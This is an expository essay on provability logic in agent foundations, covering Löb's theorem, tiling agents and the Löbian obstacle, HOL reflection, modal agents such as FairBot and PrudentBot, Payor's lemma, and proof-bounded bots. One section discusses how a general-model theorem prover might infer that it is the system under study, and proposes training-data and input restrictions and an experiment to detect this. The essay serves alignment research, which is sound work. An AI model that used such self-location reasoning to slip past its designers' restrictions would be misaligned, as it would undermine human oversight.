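Provability logic, or GL, describes how □ behaves without referring to numbers. It adds to ordinary propositional logic a rule corresponding to D1 and two axioms, D2 and □(□A → A) → □A, which is Löb's theorem as a single formula. Perini Brogi (2023), in *Theorem provers within theorem provers*, presents joint work with Marco Maggesi that formalizes GL in HOL Light, another proof assistant. They proved that GL is consistent and that it proves exactly the formulas that hold in a certain class of finite models. They also programmed a search that takes any formula of GL and returns either a theorem or a countermodel. For □p → p, a countermodel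 needs only one possible world, in which p is false and from which no world is accessible. Since □p means that p holds in every accessible world, □p is true when there are none.

Paulson wrote his formalization by hand with an interactive prover, so it shows that software can check this material but not that software would have found it. The GL procedure is better evidence for the proposal because it finds proofs of formulas about provability by itself, and because it is a decision procedure, the kind of prover that least resembles an agent.

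All these results are of little use if a proof assistant's "numbers" aren't the ordinary ones, and consistency alone doesn't guarantee that they are. For example, if ZFC, the usual axiomatic set theory, is consistent, then by the second incompleteness theorem it stays consistent when we add the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". The enlarged system proves that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, although no such proof exists.

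Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, use this example to explain why it isn't enough to know that Lean is consistent if a suitable set theory is. They prove the stronger result that a sentence about numbers and sets of numbers has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in ZFC plus infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach by the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones. They formalized one direction of this result in Lean. Statements about □ are statements about numbers, so a mathematician who accepts that set theory can also accept what Lean proves about provability.

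### An agent that wants to trust its successor

Löb's theorem matters to agent foundations because an agent that rewrites its own program or builds another agent needs some reason to expect the new one to behave well. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announces a paper on this problem, based on research by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff that participants in two MIRI workshops refined in November 2012 and April 2013. A tiling agent's decision system approves the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which can in turn approve similar agents, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

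Suppose an agent takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same T but will face situations the first agent can't foresee. From the successor's design, T can prove that if the successor does b, then □Safe(b). The first agent wants to conclude that if the successor does b, then Safe(b). For this it needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b), which by Löb's theorem T proves only for actions it already proves safe. The first agent would therefore have to approve each of the successor's possible actions in advance, which would leave little point in letting the successor decide anything. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

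The first agent could instead reason in a stronger system, T₁, which consists of T and the axiom □φ → φ for every φ, where □ still means provability in T. It could then approve a successor that uses T, but that successor couldn't approve another one that uses T, so the chain ends there. Extending T₁ in the same way to build still stronger systems allows a longer chain, but each agent must use a weaker system than the one before, while a designer would hope for each version to improve on the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff report in their abstract that technical methods can avoid the obstacle, but that the underlying puzzles are only partially addressed.

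### Reflection in HOL

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, both then at MIRI, built part of this reasoning inside a proof assistant. HOL is higher-order logic, in which one can quantify over functions and sets as well as individual objects, and HOL4 is a proof assistant that uses it. Fallenstein and Kumar wanted HOL4 to prove statements of the form "if ⌜φ⌝ is provable, then φ", which it can't do for its own full strength because of Löb's theorem.

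They therefore kept two copies of the logic apart. Outer HOL is the logic in which HOL4 proves theorems. Inner HOL is a mathematical object defined inside outer HOL, with formulas as data structures and a definition of what counts as a proof. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues had already proved that the inference system of HOL Light is sound, so any formula that inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. They still had to build one model in which ⌜φ⌝ is true only if φ holds in outer HOL.

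To do this, Fallenstein and Kumar defined a map that sends each outer object to a set that represents it in the model. A program then works through φ from its smallest parts upwards and produces a theorem for each part. For the term "Suc x", which stands for the number after x, the theorem equates the meaning of the inner term with the set that represents Suc x. The final theorem, for the whole sentence, is that ⌜φ⌝ is true in the model exactly when φ is true. Together with soundness, this gives "if ⌜φ⌝ is provable, then φ". The method also works for false sentences, because the conclusion is conditional. The program has about 1,800 lines, plus about 1,000 lines of supporting proofs.

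Fallenstein and Kumar get the model by assuming that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. They make this assumption in outer HOL but not in inner HOL. So they use a stronger system to justify trust in a weaker one, as with T₁ and T, and the same argument can't simply be repeated within inner HOL.

Fallenstein and Kumar illustrate their partial remedy with an operating system that can replace itself with an update but must never overwrite a certain file. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. Let L(t) be the assumption that there is a nested series of t strongly inaccessible cardinals. The system installs a new version v only if v comes with a proof that, for every t, L(t) implies Safe(t, v). Fallenstein and Kumar prove that if such a proof exists, then L(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v) for every t.

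To show that the original version is safe for t + 1 updates, it is enough to show that every version it would accept is safe for t updates, and L(t + 1) gives that. Each act of trust uses up one cardinal, but it also leaves one fewer update to prove safe. A new version can therefore require the same kind of proof from the version after it, which the simple tower of systems didn't allow. The argument still assumes that L(t) holds for every t. One can justify this in set theory with a Mahlo cardinal, a much larger infinity that set theorists often assume. The 2015 paper leaves a working self-modifying system to later research.

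Fallenstein and Kumar describe a less demanding kind of self-replacement in Milawa, a theorem prover that can exchange its entire proof checker for a new one. Milawa requires a proof that everything the new checker accepts was already provable under the old one. This condition relates one kind of provability to another and does not involve truth, so Löb's theorem is no obstacle. The new checker may be faster, but it can never prove anything the old one could not.

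A small Lean project, *climber*, lets a language model propose additions to a formal theory. For each axiom schema it proposes, the model must supply a Lean proof that all the schema's instances are true, and the kernel checks that proof before the schema is added. In a typical run the model proposes familiar laws of classical logic, such as the rule that two negations cancel out.

The project also contains a prepared example in which the base theory gains the axioms "if the base theory proves φ, then φ". The larger theory then proves the base theory's consistency, which the base theory provably can't do. The base theory can't because it is a fragment of propositional logic with a symbol for provability and no rules for using it, not because of Gödel's theorem, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. The example is still useful because the kernel checks the choice of new axioms as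 well as the proofs that use them.

### Self-reference without self-location

HOL4 handles inner HOL like any other mathematical object. A reader can see that inner HOL is the same logic that HOL4 implements, but that observation isn't part of the proof.

The same point applies to any prover. Suppose we give a prover with code n the conjecture "the system with code n never accepts a proof of 0 = 1". The prover works from a definition of what the system with code n does. The statement "I am the system with code n" can't be among its axioms, because a formal language like that of arithmetic has no word whose meaning depends on who is using it.

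The same conjecture could be given to a second prover, whose code is m. A proof is a string of symbols, so any proof the first prover finds is just as valid when the second produces it, even though the theorem is about the first prover. The proof therefore doesn't rely on the premise "I am the system with code n", which would be false for the second prover.

Philosophers have studied the missing premise. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), John Perry recalls following a trail of sugar round a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that the sack was his. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and adjusted the sack in his trolley only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". A fuller description of the shopper wouldn't have made him do so unless he also recognized that it described him.

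David Lewis took this further in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979). He imagined two gods who know every proposition that is true of their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which he is. On Lewis's view, they lack knowledge of which properties they themselves have. This can't be knowledge of another fact about the world, because they already know all of those.

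A prover could be in the same position as Lewis's gods. It could hold proofs of many theorems about the system with code n and still contain nothing that marks n as its own code. Self-reference is a relation between a sentence or program and its own number, and arithmetic can describe it completely. Self-location means knowing which thing in the world one is. Agent foundations uses self-reference throughout, but a self-model in the sense that matters for safety requires self-location.

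Provers that check provers are a practical test of this distinction. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a complete proof checker for Lean, written in Lean, that can check all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than Lean's own kernel. According to the paper's later published version, the checker can also check its own source code. It does so with the same functions it uses for any other file. The source code arrives as a set of definitions, and nothing in the program marks them as its own. Lean's ordinary kernel, which is written mostly in a different language, can check the same file by essentially the same steps. Only someone who compares the file with the running program can tell which run was a self-check.

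Carneiro also uses Lean to prove parts of the checker correct, which led to the discovery and repair of a soundness bug in Lean's kernel. The proof is incomplete. The theory doesn't yet cover inductive types, which Lean uses to define the natural numbers and most other structures. The project also lacks a proof that any two types of the same expression are equal by Lean's rules. Carneiro had published one, but it contained an error, so in 2024 he listed the claim as a conjecture. *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (2026) still describes the proof for all of Lean as work in progress.

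Carneiro points out that, by Gödel's theorem, Lean can't directly prove anything that would imply its own unconditional soundness. More work won't remove this limit, and neither would giving the checker a way to represent that it is checking itself. The limit depends on which axioms the proof uses, so it is the same for a person, Lean or any other program that works from Lean's axioms.

Other projects accept the limit in different ways. MetaRocq formalizes the logic of the proof assistant Rocq inside Rocq and includes a verified kernel, but its proof relies on the unproved assumption that certain computations always terminate. Candle is a verified prover for the logic of HOL Light, with a soundness result that extends to its machine code. Its developers proved that result in HOL4, so strictly speaking one program verified another rather than itself. This seems to make no difference to safety,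 because a proof about Candle has the same form whether HOL4 or Candle checks it.

*Embedded Agency* is about agents that have to reason about themselves as part of the world they are trying to change. A prover can prove a theorem that describes such an agent's self-model in detail without acquiring a self-model, just as a proof assistant can verify an operating system without acquiring a file system.

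Self-location does matter when a theorem leads to an action. The agent in the tiling problem acts when T proves that its action is safe, so something has to connect theorems about "the agent with code n" to the machine that actually has code n. The agent might reason its way to the connection, but the designer can also build it in by making the machine perform b whenever its prover shows that b is safe for the agent with code n. The agent then needs no self-model. A few lines of extra code can therefore turn a prover without any goals into a component of an agent. The kernel doesn't protect against this, because all the proofs would still be correct.

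### Where the missing premise could come from

The argument so far shows that no proof needs the premise "I am the system with code n", but not that a prover will lack it. A capable system might infer the premise from its training or its input and use it in deciding what to write, even though the premise never appears in a proof. This seems to be the most serious objection to the whole proposal, because the provers that currently work best contain general language models.

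Suppose such a model receives a conjecture about a language model that writes proofs, gets error messages back and tries again. It can notice from its training data and instructions that this description fits its own situation, just as Perry could have noticed that the trail of sugar led back to his own trolley. The fit is even closer if the conjecture describes in detail the program that runs the model.

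Preventing this would require removing the material from which the model could infer the premise. The training data would have to exclude the physical world in which computers run and people train models on them. The input would have to exclude instructions addressed to the model, comments in the code, file paths, and version numbers that indicate a date. The prover would also have to be unable to inspect its own weights or the machine it runs on, or to remember observations from one problem to the next. The training data is the hardest part, because a general model could probably reconstruct a few deleted facts about AI from everything else it has read.

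A prover trained only on formal mathematics might have seen definitions of Turing machines, programs and proof checkers, including all of Lean4Lean. But its training data would present these only as mathematical objects, with nothing to indicate that physical copies of them exist, let alone that the prover is one. It would have no concept of a user or a company to which the premise could apply. Before it could reach "I am the system with code n", it would have to form the idea of a world outside mathematics from data that hardly mentions one.

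Formal libraries are written by people and contain some informal material. They include explanatory comments in English, and many theorems are named after mathematicians. Making the training set strictly formal would mean deleting the comments and replacing the names with arbitrary labels, and the prover would probably lose some useful hints.

Training by trial and error adds information about the prover itself. A network that estimates which goals are worth more time is in effect predicting which ones its own search can finish. If proofs fail when they exceed a time limit, the network will also learn which tactics tend to be slow. One could call this a very thin model of its own abilities, but the network doesn't represent those abilities as belonging to a particular thing in the world. A chess program's estimate of its winning chances also depends on how well the program plays, and few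 people would say this means the program knows what it is.

The two kinds of prover therefore differ greatly in how much material each has for the premise. AlphaProof, which began as a language model, falls somewhere in between.

Lacking the premise doesn't limit which theorems a formal-only prover can prove, because a premise that can't occur in a proof can't make anything provable. Nobody has yet compared formal-only training with general training to see whether the formal-only prover finds proofs more slowly.

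Löb's theorem holds for every system that satisfies the three conditions, and its proof contains no information about any particular machine. Most results in agent foundations are similarly general. But a conjecture that contains the prover's own code gives the prover a detailed description of itself. Researchers who use a general model could avoid such conjectures or give them to a different prover, which by the argument above can prove them just as well.

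Researchers could also test whether telling a model that the program in a Lean statement is its own changes what it does. They could give the model the same statement many times, include that note half the time, and compare how often it succeeds, which proofs it chooses and what else it writes. A consistent difference would show that the model uses information about itself that the mathematics doesn't require. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, since a model that had already recognized itself in the statement wouldn't need the note.

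## Modal agents: game outcomes settled by a decision procedure

For some questions about idealized agents, a short calculation always finds the answer without an open-ended search for a proof. The clearest example is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players are programs. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs C (cooperate) or D (defect) once. Defecting still gives a higher payoff against any fixed move, but the opponent's move can now depend on the program it reads, so submitting a different program may change that move.

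J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting something else, because the other player's copy would then defect. Moshe Tennenholtz reproduced this result in 2004. However, adding a comment to one copy makes both defect. A program could instead run its opponent to see what the opponent does, but if the opponent does the same, neither run finishes.

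*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) instead uses programs that cooperate or defect depending on what Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove about the opponent. The programs came out of a MIRI workshop in April 2013.

### Bots written as formulas

Let X(Y) mean "program X cooperates with program Y". The main results need only four programs, or bots:

- CooperateBot always cooperates, so CooperateBot(X) is equivalent to ⊤, a sentence that is always true.
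- DefectBot always defects, so DefectBot(X) is equivalent to ⊥.
- FairBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects: FairBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot).
- PrudentBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot and a slightly stronger system proves that X defects against DefectBot. Otherwise it defects: PrudentBot(X) ↔ □X(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DefectBot)).

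The stronger system, PA+1, is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, written ¬□⊥. PA+1 proves φ exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then φ", so the formula for PrudentBot can use the same □ for both systems. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

FairBot and PrudentBot refer to themselves, which the diagonal lemma allows. Neither cooperates with a program that defects against it, because each cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and what PA proves about the opponent is true. Barasz and colleagues call such an agent unexploitable.

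All four bots are modal agents. A modal agent chooses its move using a formula of provability logic about how its opponent plays against it and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. Every mention of a move in the formula must be inside a □, so the agent responds to what is provable about the opponent. FairBot has rank 0 because it refers to no simpler agent, and PrudentBot has rank 1 because it refers to DefectBot. A program that compares source code isn't a modal agent, because it can treat two opponents differently even when PA proves they always behave alike.

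Vladimir Slepnev showed that FairBot cooperates with itself, although the match looks circular because each copy cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does. The argument also works for two FairBots with different code. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. From the definitions, PA proves □A → B and □B → A. A proof of A ∧ B would give proofs of both A and B, so PA also proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

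The two bots can be written in different programming languages and can even use formal systems that contradict each other. For example, a FairBot that uses PA+1 cooperates with one that uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. LaVictoire, Christiano and Herreshoff (2014) emphasize that this cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by switching programs, and that the players don't need to agree on anything in advance.

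### Why a program can always find the outcome

Substituting one bot's formula into the other's produces a sentence defined in terms of its own provability. For FairBot against itself, the equation is p ↔ □p. Whenever p occurs only inside boxes, the fixed-point theorem of provability logic (GL) guarantees a solution that doesn't contain p, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. For p ↔ □p, the solution is ⊤. For p ↔ ¬□p, which Gödel used in his first incompleteness theorem, the solution is ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent.

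Every match between modal agents therefore has exactly one outcome. Barasz and colleagues prove that the outcome depends only on the agents' formulas and those of the simpler agents they refer to, not on other details of their code.

A program can find the outcome because GL is decidable. If GL doesn't prove a formula, the formula fails in some finite model, and the program can calculate in advance how large a model to look for. As in the one-world countermodel to □p → p, □φ holds at a world if φ holds at every world accessible from it. In the finite models of GL, any world accessible in two steps is also accessible in one, and no path returns to its start.

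Suppose □φ fails at some world. Then φ fails at an accessible world, and we can choose one from which no world where φ fails is accessible. At that world □φ is true, and so is every box that was true at the first world. Each such step therefore makes at least one more box true, so a formula with n boxes never needs a path of more than n steps. A similar count limits how many worlds have to be accessible from each one, which leaves finitely many models to check.

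Matches are even easier to decide because the formulas contain no undetermined letters once both bots are chosen. A single chain of worlds 0, 1, 2 and so on can then replace all the models. On this chain, □φ holds at a world if φ holds at every earlier world.

1. At world 0, set every box to true, since there are no earlier worlds.
2. Use the boxes to work out each bot's move at the current world.
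3. At the next world, leave □φ true if it was true before and φ also held at the world just completed. Otherwise set it to false.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no box changes. The moves at that point are the outcome.

The procedure always stops, because a box can change from true to false but never back. The boxes at one world determine everything at the next, so once no box changes between one world and the next, the boxes stay the same at all later worlds. With n boxes, this happens by world n at the latest.

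The last value is the correct one because the early worlds describe situations that don't occur. At world 0, □⊥ is true, as if PA were inconsistent. At world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 isn't. If all these systems are consistent, only the value that eventually becomes constant is true of the ordinary numbers. If a move is constant from world n on, PA+n proves it, so the world where the value becomes constant also indicates how strong a system one needs to prove the outcome.

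The table shows four matches and lists the first bot's move before the second's. In the formulas, f means that FairBot cooperates in the match, and p means that PrudentBot does.

| Match | Formulas | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against itself | f ↔ □f | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | f ↔ □⊥ | C, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
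| PrudentBot against FairBot | p ↔ □f ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥); f ↔ □p | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | p ↔ □⊤ ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬⊤) | C, C | C, C | D, C | D, C |

In the third match, the second part of PrudentBot's condition concerns whether FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot's formula for that match is □⊥ (second row), so this part becomes □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥), which is always true. The remaining conditions are circular in the same way as those between two FairBots.

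In the fourth match, PrudentBot's condition for cooperating reduces to □□⊥, because "if PA is consistent, then a falsehood holds" means that PA is inconsistent. That formula is true at worlds 0 and 1 and false from world 2 on, so PrudentBot defects while CooperateBot cooperates. Proving this outcome requires PA+2.

The calculation consists of a list of truth values and a rule for updating them. It doesn't use the game's payoffs or represent either bot as having interests. We can still use it to answer questions that sound as if they were about trust, and we would get the same answers by working through the table by hand. This makes it a stronger example than a clever prover that happens to lack goals, because we can inspect the whole method and see that it can't contain any.

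### Why PrudentBot needs the stronger system

FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't prove that no such proof exists, because that would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. PA+1 has PA's consistency as an axiom, so it can prove that FairBot defects.

If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, its second condition against FairBot would be □¬□⊥, which is true at world 0 and false from world 1 on. This weaker version would therefore defect against FairBot and, for the same reason, against a copy of itself. Using an even stronger system for the second check would be safe and would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents.

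Barasz and colleagues prove that an agent needs some test against a third program, like PrudentBot's, to provably cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. Consider a rank-0 agent, which has no such test, with formula φ. Its move is φ(⊤) against CooperateBot and φ(□p) against FairBot, where p is the statement that the agent cooperates with FairBot. If PA proves p, it also proves □p, so □p is equivalent to ⊤ and the two moves are the same. Therefore, any rank-0 agent that provably cooperates with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot.

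The procedure can't settle whether an agent should defect against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues illustrate their view with the example of a cold. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, where it might start an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. One can write this as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet few people would feel obliged to infect their friends in return. The example is deliberately silly, but it shows that the preference for PrudentBot comes from a judgment about which things deserve cooperation.

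### Software for matches and a small search over agents

Two of the 2014 paper's authors wrote a program, published online as "provability", that checked the paper's results. One could also write a match as a single formula of GL and give it to the proof search that Perini Brogi and Maggesi built in HOL Light, which returns a theorem rather than just an answer.

In 2026, A. M. Berns published Formalized Agent Foundations, an open-source Lean library whose ModalAgents part formalizes the agents of the 2014 paper. According to Duclaux and colleagues, ModalAgents is the closest earlier work to their own, but it uses provability by proofs of any length. It therefore doesn't measure proof length, and it has no evaluator (a function that runs one program against another). Stating the matches above requires neither, because each match is a claim about formulas. The benefit of such a library is that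 Lean's kernel checks theorems about whole classes of agents, whereas a match calculator only gives results for one pair at a time.

Fast match evaluation also makes it possible to search for new agents. The closest published attempt seems to be a comment on *Is there only one FairBot?*, an online post asking whether every unexploitable rank-0 agent that cooperates with itself is equivalent to FairBot. The commenter worked with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and reported that the answer is yes if no box occurs inside another.

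This result is small enough to check by hand. Let Q say that the opponent cooperates. Only □Q, □¬Q and □⊥ matter, and they allow four cases: PA proves everything, only Q, only ¬Q, or neither. An agent chooses C or D in each case, so there are 2^4 = 16 agents, not counting equivalent ones. An unexploitable agent must defect when PA proves only ¬Q, or DefectBot will exploit it. It must also defect when PA proves neither, or it will lose to a bot with the formula □⊥, which always defects although PA can't prove this.

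That leaves four agents, with the formulas ⊥, □⊥, □Q ∧ ¬□⊥ and □Q. Only the last, which is FairBot, cooperates with itself.

The agent with the formula □□Q is also unexploitable and cooperates with itself, but PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and not with this agent. Against DefectBot, its move is given by □□⊥, which first becomes false at world 2. PA+1 therefore can't prove that the agent defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

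Claude is a general model, so this isn't an example of a non-agentic system finding a result. But a plain program could have listed the sixteen agents and tested them. The number of agents grows very quickly with formula size, and a search also needs a criterion for which agents are good.

Barasz and colleagues found several obstacles to defining a best modal agent. One is that an opponent can reward or punish any behaviour it can detect. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so CooperateBot does better against it than PrudentBot does. More generally, if two modal agents ever behave differently, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Another obstacle is the WaitFairBot family, versions of FairBot that defect at the first several worlds of the chain. A modal agent that defects against DefectBot never reaches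 mutual cooperation with any member whose initial run of defections is long enough.

Barasz and colleagues agree that nobody is likely to meet TrollBot in practice, and they leave open whether there is an elegant way to make this precise. A search program could rank agents against any chosen list of opponents, but the ranking would depend heavily on the list.

### Payor's lemma

Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) gives a shorter proof of cooperation, using James Payor's lemma that if T ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then T ⊢ x. T proves each of the following lines.

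1. x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by D1.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this proof uses neither D3 nor an extra self-referential sentence. Critch counts about six lines for the argument for group cooperation, compared with about eighteen for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

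*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) takes x to mean that everyone in a group cooperates. Then □x → x means that if there is a proof that everyone cooperates, everyone does, which we can read as "the group is trustworthy". The assumption on line 3 becomes "if the group is verifiably trustworthy, everyone cooperates", and the lemma's conclusion is that everyone cooperates.

For three agents A, B and C, let E be the statement that all three cooperate, and let □E mean that each agent's proof system proves E. Each agent cooperates if its system proves □E → E, so if all three systems prove □E → E, then E holds. This if-then statement is the lemma's assumption with E in place of x, so E is provable. The same method works for a group of any size.

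For two players, the idea suggests a bot defined by A ↔ □(□A → B), where A means that the bot cooperates and B that its opponent does. The bot cooperates if it is provable that the opponent cooperates whenever the bot provably cooperates. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a later online post, calls this bot the "Payorian FairBot", but the title of a July 2026 follow-up by the same author describes it as just the original FairBot.

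Since A is equivalent to □(□A → B), D3 gives A → □A, and then A → □□A. A also implies □(□A → B), which together with □□A gives □B, so A → □B. In the other direction, B implies □A → B, so □B implies □(□A → B), which is equivalent to A. Therefore A ↔ □B, which is the definition of FairBot. For two players, then, Payor's lemma gives a simpler proof that FairBots cooperate, but not a different bot.

The post's main point is that this proof is also easier to follow in terms of worlds. Suppose x fails at some world u. By the assumption of the lemma, □(□x → x) also fails at u, so there is a world v accessible from u where □x holds and x fails. The same reasoning at v gives a world w, accessible from v, where x fails. But □x holds at v, so x must hold at w, a contradiction. The argument goes two worlds beyond u, while the same author's attempt with Löb's theorem needed four. The author finds two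 more natural because it resembles one player imagining another who is imagining the first.

In the comments, the same author proposed a new PrudentBot that avoids the test against DefectBot. It would cooperate if PA proves that the opponent cooperates given a proof that the bot cooperates, and that the opponent defects given a proof that the bot defects. The author at first thought this looked right, but said they had no time to try it on paper or learn the automated tools.

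Later in the discussion, the author found that the bot probably fails to cooperate with FairBot. Checking the chain of worlds quickly confirms this. FairBot cooperates exactly when there is a proof that its opponent does, so the first half of the condition is automatically true. The second half is that PA doesn't prove both the bot's cooperation and its defection. The whole condition becomes □¬□⊥, which is false from world 1 on. A person had to invent the bot and decide what "prudent" should mean, but a small program could have tested the definition immediately.

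In a probabilistic version of Payor's lemma, □x means that the agents assign x a probability above some threshold, such as 90%. The usual proof of Löb's theorem then fails because D2 no longer holds. If φ and φ → ψ each have probability 91%, the probability of ψ may be only 82%. Payor's proof needs only a weaker rule, that if x → y is provable, then so is □x → □y. This rule still holds because y is at least as probable as x whenever x → y is provable.

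Paul Christiano's probability logic can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities accurately enough for the argument to work. When each member of a group has its own threshold, the highest can be used for all of them. The agents in this version are still highly idealized, because no program can compute the probabilities.

### Where the model stops

The moves of the bots above depend on whether a proof of any length exists. No program can determine this for every possible opponent, so Arbital's *Modal combat* gives the players a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any program eventually stops. The chain of worlds avoids this problem only when both players are modal agents, so it can determine FairBot's move against PrudentBot but not against an arbitrary program. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with bounded resources,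 which makes it possible to study programs that stop searching after a fixed limit.

Players also rarely have perfect access to each other's code. Barasz and colleagues caution that their theorems show that a more advanced decision theory is possible, not that it is practical. They don't think the results apply directly to people or governments.

The model also works less well in other games. In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. For any finite set of modal agents on one side, the other side has a modal agent that beats them all. So even if a player picks an agent at random, the opponent can choose one that wins with probability as close to 1 as desired, and the game between modal agents has no equilibrium. An equilibrium does exist if the agents themselves can randomize. In games with several good outcomes,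 agents like FairBot can make cooperation possible without determining which outcome to cooperate on.

Provability logic also has no quantifiers, so a modal agent can't use a condition such as "cooperate with Y if no program can exploit Y", which refers to all programs. The open problems listed by Barasz and colleagues include finding tractable ways to study agents that use such conditions. Adding quantifiers could help describe more interesting agents, but there might then be no procedure that always finds the outcome.

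Some researchers eventually came to think that decision theory with logical inductors was more promising. A commenter at the end of Arbital's page doubts that modal agents are optimal in any deeply useful sense and describes provability logic as more restrictive than logical inductors. The commenter still thinks the matches illustrate a few basic concepts well, but no longer considers them essential to MIRI's research.

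## Agents with limited proof search: a theory checked by machine in 2026

According to MIRI, some readers of the work on modal agents objected to its infinitary methods and worried that some of the results would not carry over to finite computations. In 2021, Barasz and colleagues added a note to their paper that bounded versions of its results had yet to be proved.

A program that stops searching for proofs after a fixed limit avoids the objection, but its behaviour depends on the length of proofs, which provability logic can't express. Lean has now checked a large part of the theory of such programs, and language models wrote most of the code. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether machines can do the mathematics of agent foundations.

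### What a budget changes

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study two programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma with a proof budget, meaning they can only search for proofs of at most k characters. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is a version of FairBot with this limit. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates.

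DupocBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot, and by the same reasoning CupodBot never defects against a program that cooperates with it.

The budget matters even in trivial matches. DefectBot always defects, but a formal proof of this is longer than ten characters. With a budget of ten, CupodBot therefore finds no proof and cooperates, and DefectBot exploits it. With a budget of a billion, CupodBot finds the proof and defects.

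DupocBot's move against a copy of itself is much less obvious. Critch and his coauthors asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict it. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% predicted that the search would end without a proof and the program would defect. The most common reason was that proving the copy cooperates seemed to require proving that the copy finds a proof, which required another proof, and so on, and an endless proof can't fit into k characters.

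For large k this prediction is wrong. Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion*, proves a version of Löb's theorem that takes length into account. He had posted an earlier version as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Let p[k] be a statement about the number k, such as "DupocBot with budget k cooperates with its copy". In the form that Critch and colleagues use, the theorem has one assumption and one conclusion:

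- Assumption: for some number k₁, T ⊢ □ₘ p[k] → p[k] for all k > k₁, where m = f(k).
- Conclusion: for some number k₂, T ⊢ p[k] for all k > k₂.

The assumption requires T to prove the statement for all these k as a single sentence. The function f is increasing and computable, and f(k) must eventually exceed some fixed multiple of the logarithm of k.

For DupocBot we can take f(k) = k. If there is a proof of p[k] with at most k characters, each copy finds it and cooperates, so p[k] is true. The theorem then implies that p[k] is provable for every k above some threshold. The proof avoids a regress by using a self-referential sentence, as the proof of Löb's theorem does, instead of nesting proofs inside proofs.

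The same theorem shows that two CupodBots defect against each other when k is large. The program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection therefore does worse against its own copy than the program that defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation.

The results don't require the programs to be deterministic. Critch and his coauthors also describe a version of DupocBot that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 80% when q is 90%.

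All of this depends on an assumption about the formal system. The proof of Löb's theorem uses the fact that whatever is provable is provably provable (D3). When proof length is limited, we also need to know how much longer the proof that a statement is provable is than the proof of the statement itself. Critch and his coauthors assume that a proof of k characters can be verified by another proof of at most e·k characters, for some constant e. They regard this as typical of real proof systems, but they don't prove it for a particular system.

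### DupocBot against CupodBot

The 2022 paper lists ten open problems. The third is to determine what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot and both have the same large budget. Critch and his coauthors conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but there is no obvious self-fulfilling statement to which one could apply the bounded version of Löb's theorem.

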